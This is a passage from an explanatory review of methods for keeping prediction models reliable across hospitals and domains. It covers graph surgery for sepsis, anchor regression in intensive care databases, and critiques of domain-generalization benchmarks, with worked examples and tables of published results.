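Subbaswamy and colleagues tried all three levels on records of 278,947 emergency visits to their own institution's hospital. The models predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which 2.3% of the patients developed. The features were age, gender, vital signs such as heart rate and temperature, the result of a lactate blood test, and whether a doctor had ordered that test.

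Test orders are informative because doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, patients whose blood urea nitrogen was not measured had a lower risk, probably because they had looked healthy. The framework paper also cites a study of three-year mortality in which, for 68% of laboratory tests, the time of the order predicted death better than the result did. But ordering policies vary between hospitals, so Subbaswamy and colleagues marked the arrow from sepsis to the lactate order as unstable.

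They fitted four logistic regression models:

- The unstable model used every relationship in the training data.
- The level 1 model dropped both the lactate result and the order.
- The level 2 model kept the result but treated the order as if it came from outside.
- The level 3 model was trained against whatever ordering policy gave it the largest error.

All three stable models could still use vital signs, which are largely effects of sepsis. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the models on one hundred simulated hospitals, which they created by giving the real patients different weights. Each hospital had its own ordering policy and otherwise matched the original.

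The stable models had lower Brier scores than the unstable one when the odds of a lactate test being ordered were less than about 2.7 times as high for patients with sepsis as for those without it (a log odds ratio below 1). The level 3 model's error hardly changed between policies, and its worst-case score was the best, though only slightly better than the level 2 model's. With log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the level 3 model did worse than the level 2 model. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the level 2 model might be preferable on average.

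The simulated policies cover log odds ratios from about −6 to 8. A negative value means that doctors order lactate tests more often for patients without sepsis than for patients with it, which is hard to imagine in a real hospital because suspected sepsis is a common reason to order the test. Much of the range in which the stable models did better is therefore of little practical interest. The simulation also changed only the mechanism that the stable models were built to ignore, so it shows that the methods work if the graph is right but doesn't test that assumption.

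### The price of stability

In their preprint on the hierarchy, Subbaswamy and colleagues give a linear example of the accuracy that can be lost by ignoring an unstable effect. The effect had a strength of 5 in the training data, and they drew its strength in new environments from a normal distribution centred on that value. The model that used the effect was more accurate on average until the standard deviation reached about 3.1, roughly 60% of the training strength. The stable model performed better in the worst case at every standard deviation they tried.

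Their tests on real shifts used bicycle rentals, with the weather as the features and the seasons as the domains. In the preprint, they compared a model using all the weather variables with one using only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had selected as stable. In new seasons, the full model had an average squared error of 51 and the stable model 58. But the gap between the best and worst results was 105 for the full model and 35 for the stable model. The algorithm had used data from all four seasons to choose the features, which a developer facing an unknown season couldn't do.

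The graph surgery paper used the same data, with a graph that its authors proposed. Each row gives the average squared error in one season. Two of the methods, feature selection and anchor regression (which the next section covers), had no training data from that season.

| New season | Ordinary regression | Graph surgery | Stable feature selection | Anchor regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
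| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 42.2 | 20.5 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 31.4 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 32.2 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 46.1 | 39.2 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Subbaswamy and colleagues note that surgery tended to beat ordinary regression in the seasons that were hard to predict. This is true of three of the four seasons they mention. In the fourth, season 3 of the second year, ordinary regression had its largest error and surgery's was considerably larger, so surgery had the higher worst-case error. Its average error over all eight rows was also higher, at 34.7 compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression. The graph may be wrong, or the seasons may not differ enough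 in the ways it describes.

A wrong graph can remove the guarantee altogether. In the lung cancer example, surgery relies on chest pain being recorded the same way everywhere. If one hospital records only severe pain, the stable model will be wrong there, and the training hospital's data would not have revealed the problem. Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge in the framework paper that adding or reversing a single arrow can change whether a model is stable, and that drawing a whole graph with confidence becomes difficult as the number of variables grows.

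Developers can also learn the graph from data, as *I-SPEC* (2020) proposes, although causal discovery has the problems described in the previous section. *I-SPEC* argues for using a graph because it shows which changes a model can withstand. A method that only looks for relationships shared by several hospitals might find one that holds when the X-ray equipment changes but not when the imaging protocol does, and its developers wouldn't know.

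### Evidence from real hospitals

There is good evidence that models can fail when they are moved between hospitals. The framework paper describes a study in which Zech and colleagues trained a model to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model was very accurate at the medical centre where they developed it but much less accurate at similar centres. It had relied partly on the style of the images, such as their text and orientation, which depended on the equipment and technicians' habits.

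The evidence that stable models would do better is much weaker. A direct test would be to train a stable model and a full model on the same patients and compare them at hospitals that neither had seen. None of the experiments described here did this. Nestor and colleagues studied a real change at one hospital and didn't test a stable or causal model. The sepsis experiment used real patients but simulated hospitals. The hospital mortality task in the sixteen-task comparison tested models on patients with different insurance rather than on patients at another hospital.

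Together, these experiments favour a stable model when one known mechanism changes a lot, and a full model when the change is moderate or of an unknown kind. A hospital usually has some information about which case applies. If it knows that its policy for ordering lactate tests differs from the training hospital's, it has a specific reason to prefer a model that ignores test orders.

It's unclear whether any hospital uses a model built with these methods. AI in Medicine's *Dataset Shift in Clinical AI*, a newsletter for physicians, describes them as still mainly confined to academic settings. This is weak evidence, since a company could use such a method without publishing it. Saria is affiliated with a company, Bayesian Health, as well as with Johns Hopkins University, but that alone doesn't show that any of the company's products use graph surgery. The manual version, in which an expert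 removes a relationship they expect to change, is easier to adopt. To delete the asthma curve from a readable model, the expert needs to understand only that one relationship.

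## Anchor regression in intensive care: a compromise for shifts of limited size

The models in the previous section entirely remove any relationship that developers expect to change, and a developer who follows the theorem about causal parents drops every feature that isn't a cause. Both approaches make sense when the change could be very large. If a new hospital differs moderately from the training hospitals, it is better to give the unreliable features less weight than to drop them.

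### The best predictor for a limited shift

Take the earlier example with one cause and one effect, Y = X1 + e and X2 = Y + n, where all variances are 1. In a new domain X2 moves up or down by d, and d² is at most C. Consider the predictor

(1 − b)X1 + bX2

which gives the effect a weight of b. It misses Y by (1 − b)e − bn − bd, so its average squared error is

(1 − b)² + b²(1 + d²)

The worst case is d² = C. The weight b = 1/(2 + C) minimizes the worst-case error, which is then (1 + C)/(2 + C).

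| C | Largest shift | Best weight on X2 | Worst-case error, best predictor | Worst-case error, (X1 + X2)/2 | Worst-case error, X1 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 98 | 9.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 25 | 1 |

At C = 2, the causal predictor and the ordinary one have the same worst-case error, and a predictor between them has a worst-case error 25% lower. The best predictor approaches the causal one as C grows, but it still gives X2 some weight as long as the shift has a limit.

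The compromise does worse than ordinary regression when there is no shift. With b = 0.25, its error is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for ordinary regression. If the developer underestimates the shift, the compromise can also do worse than the causal predictor, but only once d² exceeds 2C + 2. If something replaces X2 with a fixed value a, the error with b = 0.25 is 1.06 + a²/16, which is only slightly above the causal predictor's when a is small.

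### Anchor regression

This calculation requires knowing which feature will shift and by how much. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating both from differences within the training data. The user chooses an anchor A, an external variable that makes the data vary, such as the hospital or the year of admission. The model doesn't use the anchor as a feature, so it can make predictions for hospitals that aren't in the training data.

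Let R be the outcome minus the prediction for one patient. Anchor regression chooses the linear predictor that minimizes

E[R²] + (γ − 1) · E[(E[R | A])²]

If the anchor is the hospital, E[R | A] is the average of R in a given hospital. When γ is above 1, anchor regression penalizes a model that predicts too high in one hospital and too low in another, even if the errors cancel out overall.

Suppose there are two training hospitals of equal size, and X2 is 1 higher than usual in one and 1 lower in the other. The average of R is −b in the first hospital and b in the second, so the whole expression equals

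(1 − b)² + b²(1 + γ)

This is the worst-case error from before with γ in place of C. Minimizing it therefore gives the best predictor for new hospitals where X2 shifts by up to √γ times as much as it did in training.

Several familiar methods are special cases. At γ = 0, the method subtracts each hospital's averages from the data before fitting, and b is 1/2. At γ = 1, the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary regression on the pooled data, and b is 1/3. Ordinary regression on data from several hospitals thus already protects against new shifts as large as those in its training data. As γ grows without limit, the method picks the most accurate predictor among those with an average error of zero in every hospital, if any exist. This is the instrumental-variable solution, which in the example is the causal predictor X1.

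Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the connection between the penalty and the worst case holds for linear models in general. The error in any domain is the sum of a noise term, which shifts don't affect, and the square of the average residual. In a linear model the average residual is proportional to the shift, so making the shift √γ times as large multiplies the squared average residual by γ. Minimizing the penalized error is therefore the same as minimizing the worst-case error over all shifts in the directions the anchor produced in training, up to γ times their squared size in training.

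The theorem assumes that nothing else in the system affects the anchor. The anchor doesn't have to be a valid instrument, so it may act directly on the outcome or on hidden variables. The guarantee then covers shifts in those too, but the solution for very large γ may no longer be causal. The theorem also assumes that every relationship is linear, and that the relationships and the amount of noise stay the same in the new domain, so that domains differ only in how far some variables have moved. The guarantee doesn't cover a hospital where doctors order a test for different reasons, or a shift in a direction that never occurred in training.

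### How much protection to ask for

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, suggest a more intuitive way to set the degree of caution. They treat training and test domains as draws from one population, and minimize the error that a model stays below in a chosen share α of domains. This is the median error across domains at α = 0.5 and the worst-case error at α = 1. They prove that, under certain conditions, the method recovers the causal predictor as α approaches 1.

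For normally distributed data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues had already derived the γ that corresponds to each α. Ordinary regression, with γ = 1, minimizes the error at the 68th percentile. Minimizing it at the 95th percentile requires a γ of 3.84, and at the 99.9th a γ of 10.8. If the shifts in X2 are normally distributed with variance 1, the best weights on X2 for those two percentiles are 0.17 and 0.08. So even someone who wants protection in 999 of 1,000 hospitals shouldn't drop the effect altogether. With a weight of 0.08, the error at the 99.9th percentile is 0.92, still lower than the causal predictor's.

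These figures depend on the assumption that the new hospital comes from the same population as the training hospitals. Estimating a high percentile also takes many domains, so a developer with data from six hospitals has to extrapolate.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the idea on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, with the date as the anchor and the weather as the features. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest error at the 90th percentile of daily error, 10% below that of ordinary regression. For the easiest days, a γ below 1 was best. They chose these values on the same held-out days that they report, so the 10% is probably somewhat optimistic. In the previous section's season-by-season comparison on the same data, anchor regression was never worse than ordinary regression and never more than 3% better.

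### Nine intensive care databases

In the largest test so far, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients. They expected the method to help with associations that vary between hospitals. For example, doctors give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, to severely ill patients, so those who receive them die more often, and the strength of that association depends on how readily a hospital prescribes the drugs.

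The models predict four outcomes:

- the level of creatinine in the blood 24 hours later
- acute kidney injury within 48 hours
- the level of lactate in the blood 4 hours later
- circulatory failure within 8 hours

Creatinine rises when the kidneys work poorly, and high lactate is part of the definition of circulatory failure. The features, which nobody sorted into causes and effects, include vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, summarized over the previous 8 or 24 hours in 100 to 200 columns.

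Londschien and colleagues fitted linear models and developed anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to boosted trees. For a numerical outcome, it works as follows.

1. Start by predicting the average outcome for everyone.
2. For each patient, compute the current residual and add γ − 1 times the average residual in that patient's database.
3. Fit a small decision tree to these numbers.
4. Set the values at the ends of the tree's branches so that they minimize the penalized error.
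5. Add a tenth of the tree's output to the predictions, and repeat from step 2 until there are 1,000 trees.

At γ = 1 this is ordinary boosting, which was a strong baseline in the earlier comparisons. The guarantee for linear models doesn't apply to the trees, so the penalty is a plausible heuristic for them.

The anchor is the database a patient comes from. Londschien and colleagues treated six databases as the core and tested models on each one after training them on the other five. They expected the remaining three to differ most and used them only for testing in this part of the study. One of these covers a children's hospital, and another includes only patients with a suspected infection. The table shows the largest reductions in squared error for creatinine, compared with no penalty. A dash means they don't describe a gain.

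| Database | Where the patients come from | Patients | Boosted trees | Linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUMCdb | Amsterdam | 19,993 | – | – |
| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 188,257 | about 1% | minor |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | about 1% | – |
| MIMIC-III | Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | about 1% | minor |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | – | – |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 21,403 | – | 1–3% |
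| NWICU (test only) | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 22,969 | about 1% | – |
| PICdb (test only) | Children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | 12,565 | about 3% | 1–3% |
| Zigong (test only) | Patients with infections in Zigong, China | 2,583 | – | 1–3% |

For acute kidney injury, the boosted trees improved by about 1% in some databases and about 4% in the children's hospital, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a model picks out rare events. The penalty also improved predictions of lactate and circulatory failure in some databases, often the three used only for testing. Londschien and colleagues acknowledge that the results are "not uniformly positive".

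### Are the gains large enough to matter?

A 1% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 0.5% smaller, which no doctor would notice in a single prediction. Error also differs between databases by much more than the penalty reduces it.

Londschien and colleagues argue that percentages understate the gains. They asked how many patients from the target hospital a model trained only on those patients would need to match the model trained elsewhere. The penalty roughly doubled this number in the best cases, which were MIMIC-III for the boosted trees and eICU, SICdb and Zigong for the linear model. The researchers also cite earlier work on the same data, which found that doubling the number of local patients helps about as much as quadrupling the external data. The penalty's gain is a good result for a method that requires no new data.

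Both ways of counting are correct. They differ so much because accuracy improves very slowly after the first few thousand patients, so a 1% gain can equal the improvement from adding thousands more. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model should look at the error itself. The number of patients is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add the penalty or negotiate access to another database.

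However, these gains are the best across a range of penalties γ, and a developer has to choose γ before seeing outcomes from the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues left out one core database at a time and chose the γ with the lowest average error. This typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the other three. A developer who follows this procedure would therefore get only part of the gain in the hospitals that need it most, and none if the procedure selects γ = 1.

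The children's hospital shows that γ may need to be much larger than a developer would choose from the core data. Average log creatinine is between 0.12 and 0.27 in the six core databases, but −0.38 in the children's hospital. The hospital therefore differs from each of the six by at least 0.50, more than three times the largest difference among them. Because γ scales with the square of the shift, this suggests a value above ten, although the features presumably account for part of the difference.

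Choosing γ for the worst database instead of the average one doesn't solve the problem, because some databases are harder to predict than others, and the one with the largest error may not have shifted the most. In the linear models, the best γ also depends on the ordinary regularization, which shrinks coefficients to prevent overfitting. Increasing this regularization tenfold reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten.

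### Do the most dissimilar hospitals gain most?

According to the theorem, the penalty should help most where the shift is large and in a familiar direction. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the gains are greatest in the most dissimilar databases, but their results only partly support this conclusion.

In percentage terms, the children's hospital gained most from the boosted trees on creatinine and kidney injury, as expected from the theorem. But the Chicago hospitals, which had also been marked in advance as dissimilar, gained no more on creatinine than three of the core databases did. Measured in patients, the children's hospital's gain was relatively small, and MIMIC-III was the best case for the boosted trees. MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, which was in the training data. The two databases use different record systems, so they may differ more than one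 would expect, but MIMIC-III isn't obviously an unfamiliar hospital.

Londschien and colleagues also tried other anchors, including each patient's diagnosis codes. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they depend on what happened to the patient, which violates the assumption that nothing in the system affects the anchor. For lactate, the penalty could still improve the linear model in Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital with every anchor they tried, even when each patient counted as a separate group.

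They see this as a sign that the method is robust, which is useful in practice. But the result also weakens the evidence for the theory. If almost any anchor helps, the penalty may work partly for reasons unrelated to shifts between hospitals, such as restraining the model much as ordinary regularization does. The trade-off between γ and ordinary regularization in the linear models fits this explanation. One could test it by using randomly assigned patient groups as the anchor, since they contain no information about how hospitals differ.

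### A few patients from the new hospital

Londschien and colleagues also studied the case where outcomes are available for some of the new hospital's patients. They adjusted the external model to samples of these patients, starting with 25. For the boosted trees, they kept each tree's structure and moved the values at the ends of its branches towards those that fitted the new patients. They compared the adjusted model with the unadjusted external model and with a model trained only on the new patients.

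The external model is best when a hospital has data from very few local patients. With more patients, it's better to adjust the model using their data, and with enough, the hospital can ignore the external data. For AUMCdb, eICU, HiRID and the two Boston databases, the external data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and stopped being useful once there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients.

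In the children's hospital, models trained on the external data predicted creatinine and lactate only about as well as models trained on 100 local patients. The external training data for creatinine covered about 160,000 patients in the core databases, so even a very large dataset can be of little use in an unfamiliar hospital. The 3% gain from the penalty is small compared with the gain that a few hundred local records could provide. In this study, then, the penalty is most useful to a hospital that is moderately similar to the training hospitals and has no outcome data of its own yet.

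### Evidence for causal predictors or against strict ones?

The success of a partial penalty is some evidence against strict causal selection. The models kept every available feature, and the γ that worked best on average among the core databases was between 1 and 4. By the theorem, these values protect against shifts at most twice as large as those in training. The theorem for causal parents assumes much stronger interventions on the other features, which don't seem to occur between ordinary adult intensive care units. But the comparison is indirect, because Londschien and colleagues didn't fit a model using only causes.

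It's tempting to see the gains as evidence for causal predictors too, since a higher γ moves the model away from ordinary regression and, with a valid instrument, towards the causal solution. But hospitals aren't valid instruments if they differ in hidden causes of the outcome. Take the earlier example of a hidden confounder, X = H + u and Y = X + H + e, where H could be how ill patients are when they arrive. The causal effect of X is 1. Suppose that H is 1 higher than usual in one training hospital and 1 lower in another. Anchor regression then gives X a weight of

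(3 + 2γ)/(2 + γ)

which is 1.67 for ordinary regression and rises towards 2 as γ grows. The penalty moves the model away from the causal effect, and it is right to do so. If H rises by m in a new hospital, the predictor 2X has an error of 2 whatever m is, while the causal predictor has an error of 2 + m². Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar simulation in which the true causal effect predicted worse than ordinary regression and anchor regression at every size of shift.

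*Anti-causal domain generalization* (Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that does not try to find causes. It is designed for features that are effects of the outcome, and it penalizes weight on the combinations of features that vary most between domains. Developers can measure that variation without knowing any outcomes.

So the intensive care results support favouring relationships that are similar across hospitals, whether or not they are causal. Developers with data from several hospitals can check their own features in a comparable way by leaving out one hospital at a time and plotting the error on the held-out hospital against γ. If the error keeps falling as γ grows, the hospitals differ so much that assuming a limited shift has no benefit, and only the most stable relationships are worth using. If the error is lowest at a moderate γ, as it mostly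 was in cross-validation on the core databases, dropping every unstable feature would reduce accuracy.

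## Do the benchmarks contain shifts that break non-causal features?

Adult intensive care units seem to differ only moderately, and the same may be true of the domains in most datasets researchers use. This gives defenders of causal predictors a good reply to the negative results. A model limited to causal features can outperform one that uses every feature only if the other features become much less predictive of the outcome in the test domains. If that never happens in a benchmark, the model that uses every feature will do better, but we can't infer from this how it would perform if those features stopped being predictive.

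Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that tells cows from camels. If the cows in the training photos usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, the model may learn to use the ground instead of the animal to classify the photos. Researchers call an unreliable clue like this a shortcut or a spurious correlation. If the cows in the test set still stand on grass, the model can score well by using the shortcut.

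### Accuracy on the line

Researchers usually don't know which shortcuts a model uses, so they look for indirect evidence. They train many models on the same data and plot each one's accuracy in a new domain against its in-domain accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong positive correlation between the two, known as accuracy on the line, across model architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training. They found weaker correlations for some artificially altered images and for a dataset of tissue samples, and Liu and colleagues found a weak one in WhyShift's tabular data.

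Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define the pattern by the condition

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε for every model f

Here acc_ID and acc_OOD are in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, a is the slope of the line, and ε is a small tolerance. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. If a is negative, models with higher in-domain accuracy have lower out-of-domain accuracy.

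The earlier example, Y = X1 + e and X2 = Y + n, shows why a rising line suggests that a benchmark contains no harmful shortcut. The table gives the average squared error of three models that put different weights on the effect X2 and the rest on the cause X1.

| Weight on X2 | Training data | X2 shifts by 0.5 | X2 shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (causal predictor) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
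| 0.5 (all-features predictor) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2 |

After a small shift, the models rank in the same order as in training. Shuffling X2, as in the proof of the theorem, removes its association with the outcome and reverses the ranking.

This inference depends on which models one compares. Suppose several developers all fit (X1 + X2)/2 from samples of different sizes, so their models have different amounts of estimation error. The models that do better in training will also do better on the shuffled data, even though each has an error of at least 2 there, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. A rising line is evidence against a harmful shortcut only if the models differ enough in how much they rely on it.

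Nastl and Hardt's comparison is less susceptible to this problem because some of their models could use only causes. Up to error bars, those models were less accurate both in-domain and out-of-domain than models that could also use other features, so the feature sets with higher in-domain accuracy also had higher out-of-domain accuracy.

### Are the benchmarks misspecified?

Ordinary training often has the highest accuracy in new domains, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found on DomainBed, and better in-domain accuracy usually comes with better out-of-domain accuracy. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that both results are artifacts of benchmarks whose test data contain no harmful changes in shortcuts.

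They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that still shows accuracy on the line is therefore misspecified as a test of whether models rely on spurious features. Most of the leading datasets they audited show it. They list the few well-specified datasets and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones.

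The criticism probably applies to some of the sixteen tabular tasks, such as diabetes, but it can't explain all of their results. In two tasks, the shift seems to have damaged the link between the outcome and its effects, but predicting from both causes and effects was still more accurate than predicting from causes alone.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests another reason why methods for removing shortcuts do poorly on benchmarks like DomainBed. These methods work best when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot between domains, as colour does in ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. Subtle changes spread over many dimensions can weaken the conditions the methods need. Poor results on DomainBed may therefore mean either that the data contain no harmful shortcut or that they contain one the methods can't find. In the second case, an expert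 who knew the shortcut could still improve the model.

### Reversals hidden by averages

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a shortcut may fail for some kinds of cases in a new domain even when average accuracy there rises with accuracy in the training domain. They look for these cases with a method called OODSelect.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same training domains, and record which examples from the new domain each model classifies correctly.
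2. Choose a subset size, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-domain accuracy. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually.
3. Calculate the correlation again using models that played no part in the search.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with unusual accuracies can't affect it much.

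| Dataset and task | Test examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, any abnormal finding | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, tumours, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
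| Camelyon, tumours, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, animals in camera-trap photos | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS, objects in photos | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS, objects in sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The reversal is clearest in the chest X-rays, where the correlation is −0.99 for a subset of 30,000 images (42% of the total). The evidence is weakest for PACS and hospital 5, where the rank correlation is positive, so the negative correlation probably comes from a minority of unusual models. Salaudeen and colleagues nevertheless write that rank correlations do not change their conclusions.

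They also checked that the reversals didn't come only from taking subsets or picking difficult examples. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and in subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples the correlation was usually near zero. In Terra Incognita, OODSelect tended to pick partly hidden animals and infrared images, and to leave out centered animals photographed in daylight. In the X-rays, a label for miscellaneous pleural conditions applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images. The difference is real but too small for a hospital to identify the affected patients from the label.

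A reversed subset can be large even when few of its images cause the reversal. Suppose OODSelect finds 5,000 images on which the better models do worse, then adds 50,000 that every model classifies correctly. The added images raise every model's accuracy but hardly change the correlation, so the reversed subset now has 55,000 images. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the accuracy gap. It can be −0.9 whether the best models are 20 points worse than the others or 0.2 points.

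A more serious problem is that OODSelect uses the outcomes to choose the examples, which can create an outcome-conditional shift that the new domain doesn't have. Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that look the same, and 70 of them have an abnormal finding. A good model predicts a finding for all of them and is right 70 times, while a bad model predicts none and is right 30 times. If the selected subset contains the 30 patients without a finding and only 20 of those with one, the bad model is right for 60% of the subset and the good model for 40%, although neither used a shortcut. Testing other models on the subset doesn't rule this out, because other good models would also predict a finding for these patients.

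One of their results suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They also tested vision-language models, which classify images from written descriptions and hadn't been explicitly trained on these datasets. If OODSelect had only collected patients with unusual outcomes, better vision-language models should also do worse on its subsets. Instead, they did better, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. This is consistent with the other models having learned shortcuts from the training domains. But images that are easy for all the trained models may still separate good vision-language models from bad ones, which alone could make the correlation positive. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that vision-language models are robust, partly because the datasets may have been in their pretraining data.

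Running OODSelect on held-out data from the training domains would help settle this. If similar reversals appeared there, the move to a new domain couldn't be their cause. Salaudeen and colleagues seem not entirely certain themselves. They write in the preprint that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the abstract on the NeurIPS site that it "can be" one.

Even if a reversal comes from a shortcut, it doesn't show that a causal predictor would do better on the same cases. The models in this study differed in architecture, pretraining and settings, and none was restricted to causes. A more direct test would use OODSelect on Nastl and Hardt's all-features models to find a reversed subset for each task, then check whether their causal-feature models do better on it.

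### Reported wins for causal methods

The clearest gains come from datasets built to contain a harmful shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* describes a version of ColoredMNIST in which colour is associated with the label in the same direction in two domains and in the opposite direction in a third. The baseline methods did well in the first two domains and badly in the third. Adding another domain with the usual association didn't help much, but adding one with the reversed association brought the baselines' worst accuracy much closer to their typical accuracy. A special method is therefore most useful when a shortcut's association with the label is in the same direction throughout the training data and reverses only later.

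The size of the advantage also varies greatly between versions of the dataset. In the experiments by Kaur and colleagues, ordinary training was right only 31% of the time when colour shifted. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports much milder results for its version:

| Method | Accuracy in the new domain, 500 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 69% | 90% |
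| IRM | 72% | 91% |
| Training on grey images | 82% | 93% |

A model without access to colour can't use it as a shortcut. Its lead over ordinary training falls from 13 points to 3 as the training set grows, so more data can remove most of the disadvantage of ordinary training, even in a dataset designed around a shortcut.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) claim that a causally motivated method outperforms others on Terra Incognita and on Spurious PACS, a version of PACS with a deliberate shortcut. The Spurious PACS result is the same kind of evidence as a result on ColoredMNIST. The Terra Incognita result is more interesting because the dataset consists of real photographs, but it seems to conflict with the criticism of benchmarks. With the usual choice of test location, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy on Terra Incognita have a correlation of 0.89, so by that criterion it should be a poor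 test of whether models rely on shortcuts. Either the method helps for some other reason, or a benchmark can contain harmful shortcuts even when the two accuracies are strongly correlated.

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, also report consistent improvements on images from several domains. They try to identify causal features directly instead of relying on invariance across the training domains. Their method replaces one part of a model's internal representation of an image and checks whether the prediction is still correct. But this measures what the model relies on, so if cows stand on grass in every training domain, replacing the part that represents grass will cause mistakes, and the method may count grass as a causal feature.

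The most relevant claim for tabular data comes from *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026). CAFE creates new features by transforming and combining the original ones. It uses causal discovery to sort the features into direct causes of the outcome, indirect causes and others, then searches for useful combinations, favoring those that involve causes. On US census data, models using CAFE's features kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their in-domain performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. GRFG, a similar method without causal guidance, did worse than the original features in two of these three shifts.

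This compares two ways of constructing features. It doesn't test causes alone against all features, because CAFE can still use features that aren't causes, including effects of the outcome. Like the shift gap, the share of performance a model keeps means little without the performance itself.

Causal guidance also improved CAFE when there was no shift. Replacing the causal groups with groups based on correlation lowered the score by 8% on a wine-quality dataset and 3% on a house-price dataset. The causal groups may therefore help partly by showing which combinations are worth trying, whether or not causal relationships are more stable.

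Malarkkan and colleagues also tested artificial shifts, under which CAFE's performance fell about a third or a quarter as much as that of the strongest rivals. They say these shifts preserve the mechanisms that relate the variables. But if every mechanism stays the same, the theorem gives no reason to prefer causes to effects.

### How often do shortcuts break?

Critics of the benchmarks are right that a test can show whether a method copes with a broken shortcut only if the test contains one. But a benchmark chosen because shortcuts fail in it can't show how often they fail in practice.

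A developer needs both pieces of information. In the earlier example, shuffling X2 raises the all-features predictor's error from 0.5 to 2, while the causal predictor's stays at 1. If X2 loses its link to the outcome in a share p of new domains and nothing changes in the rest, the two have the same average error when

0.5(1 − p) + 2p = 1

which gives p = 1/3. The causal predictor is better on average only if the link breaks in more than a third of new domains. If a broken link raised the error to 10 instead of 2, about one domain in twenty would be enough.

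A well-specified benchmark can measure the error after the link breaks, but estimating p requires a sample of domains that nobody chose for their results, such as all the hospitals that adopted a particular model in a given year. Existing benchmarks aren't such a sample, because researchers tend to split data by whatever the records contain, such as state, hospital or race. The lack of broken links in many benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that broken links are rare in practice.

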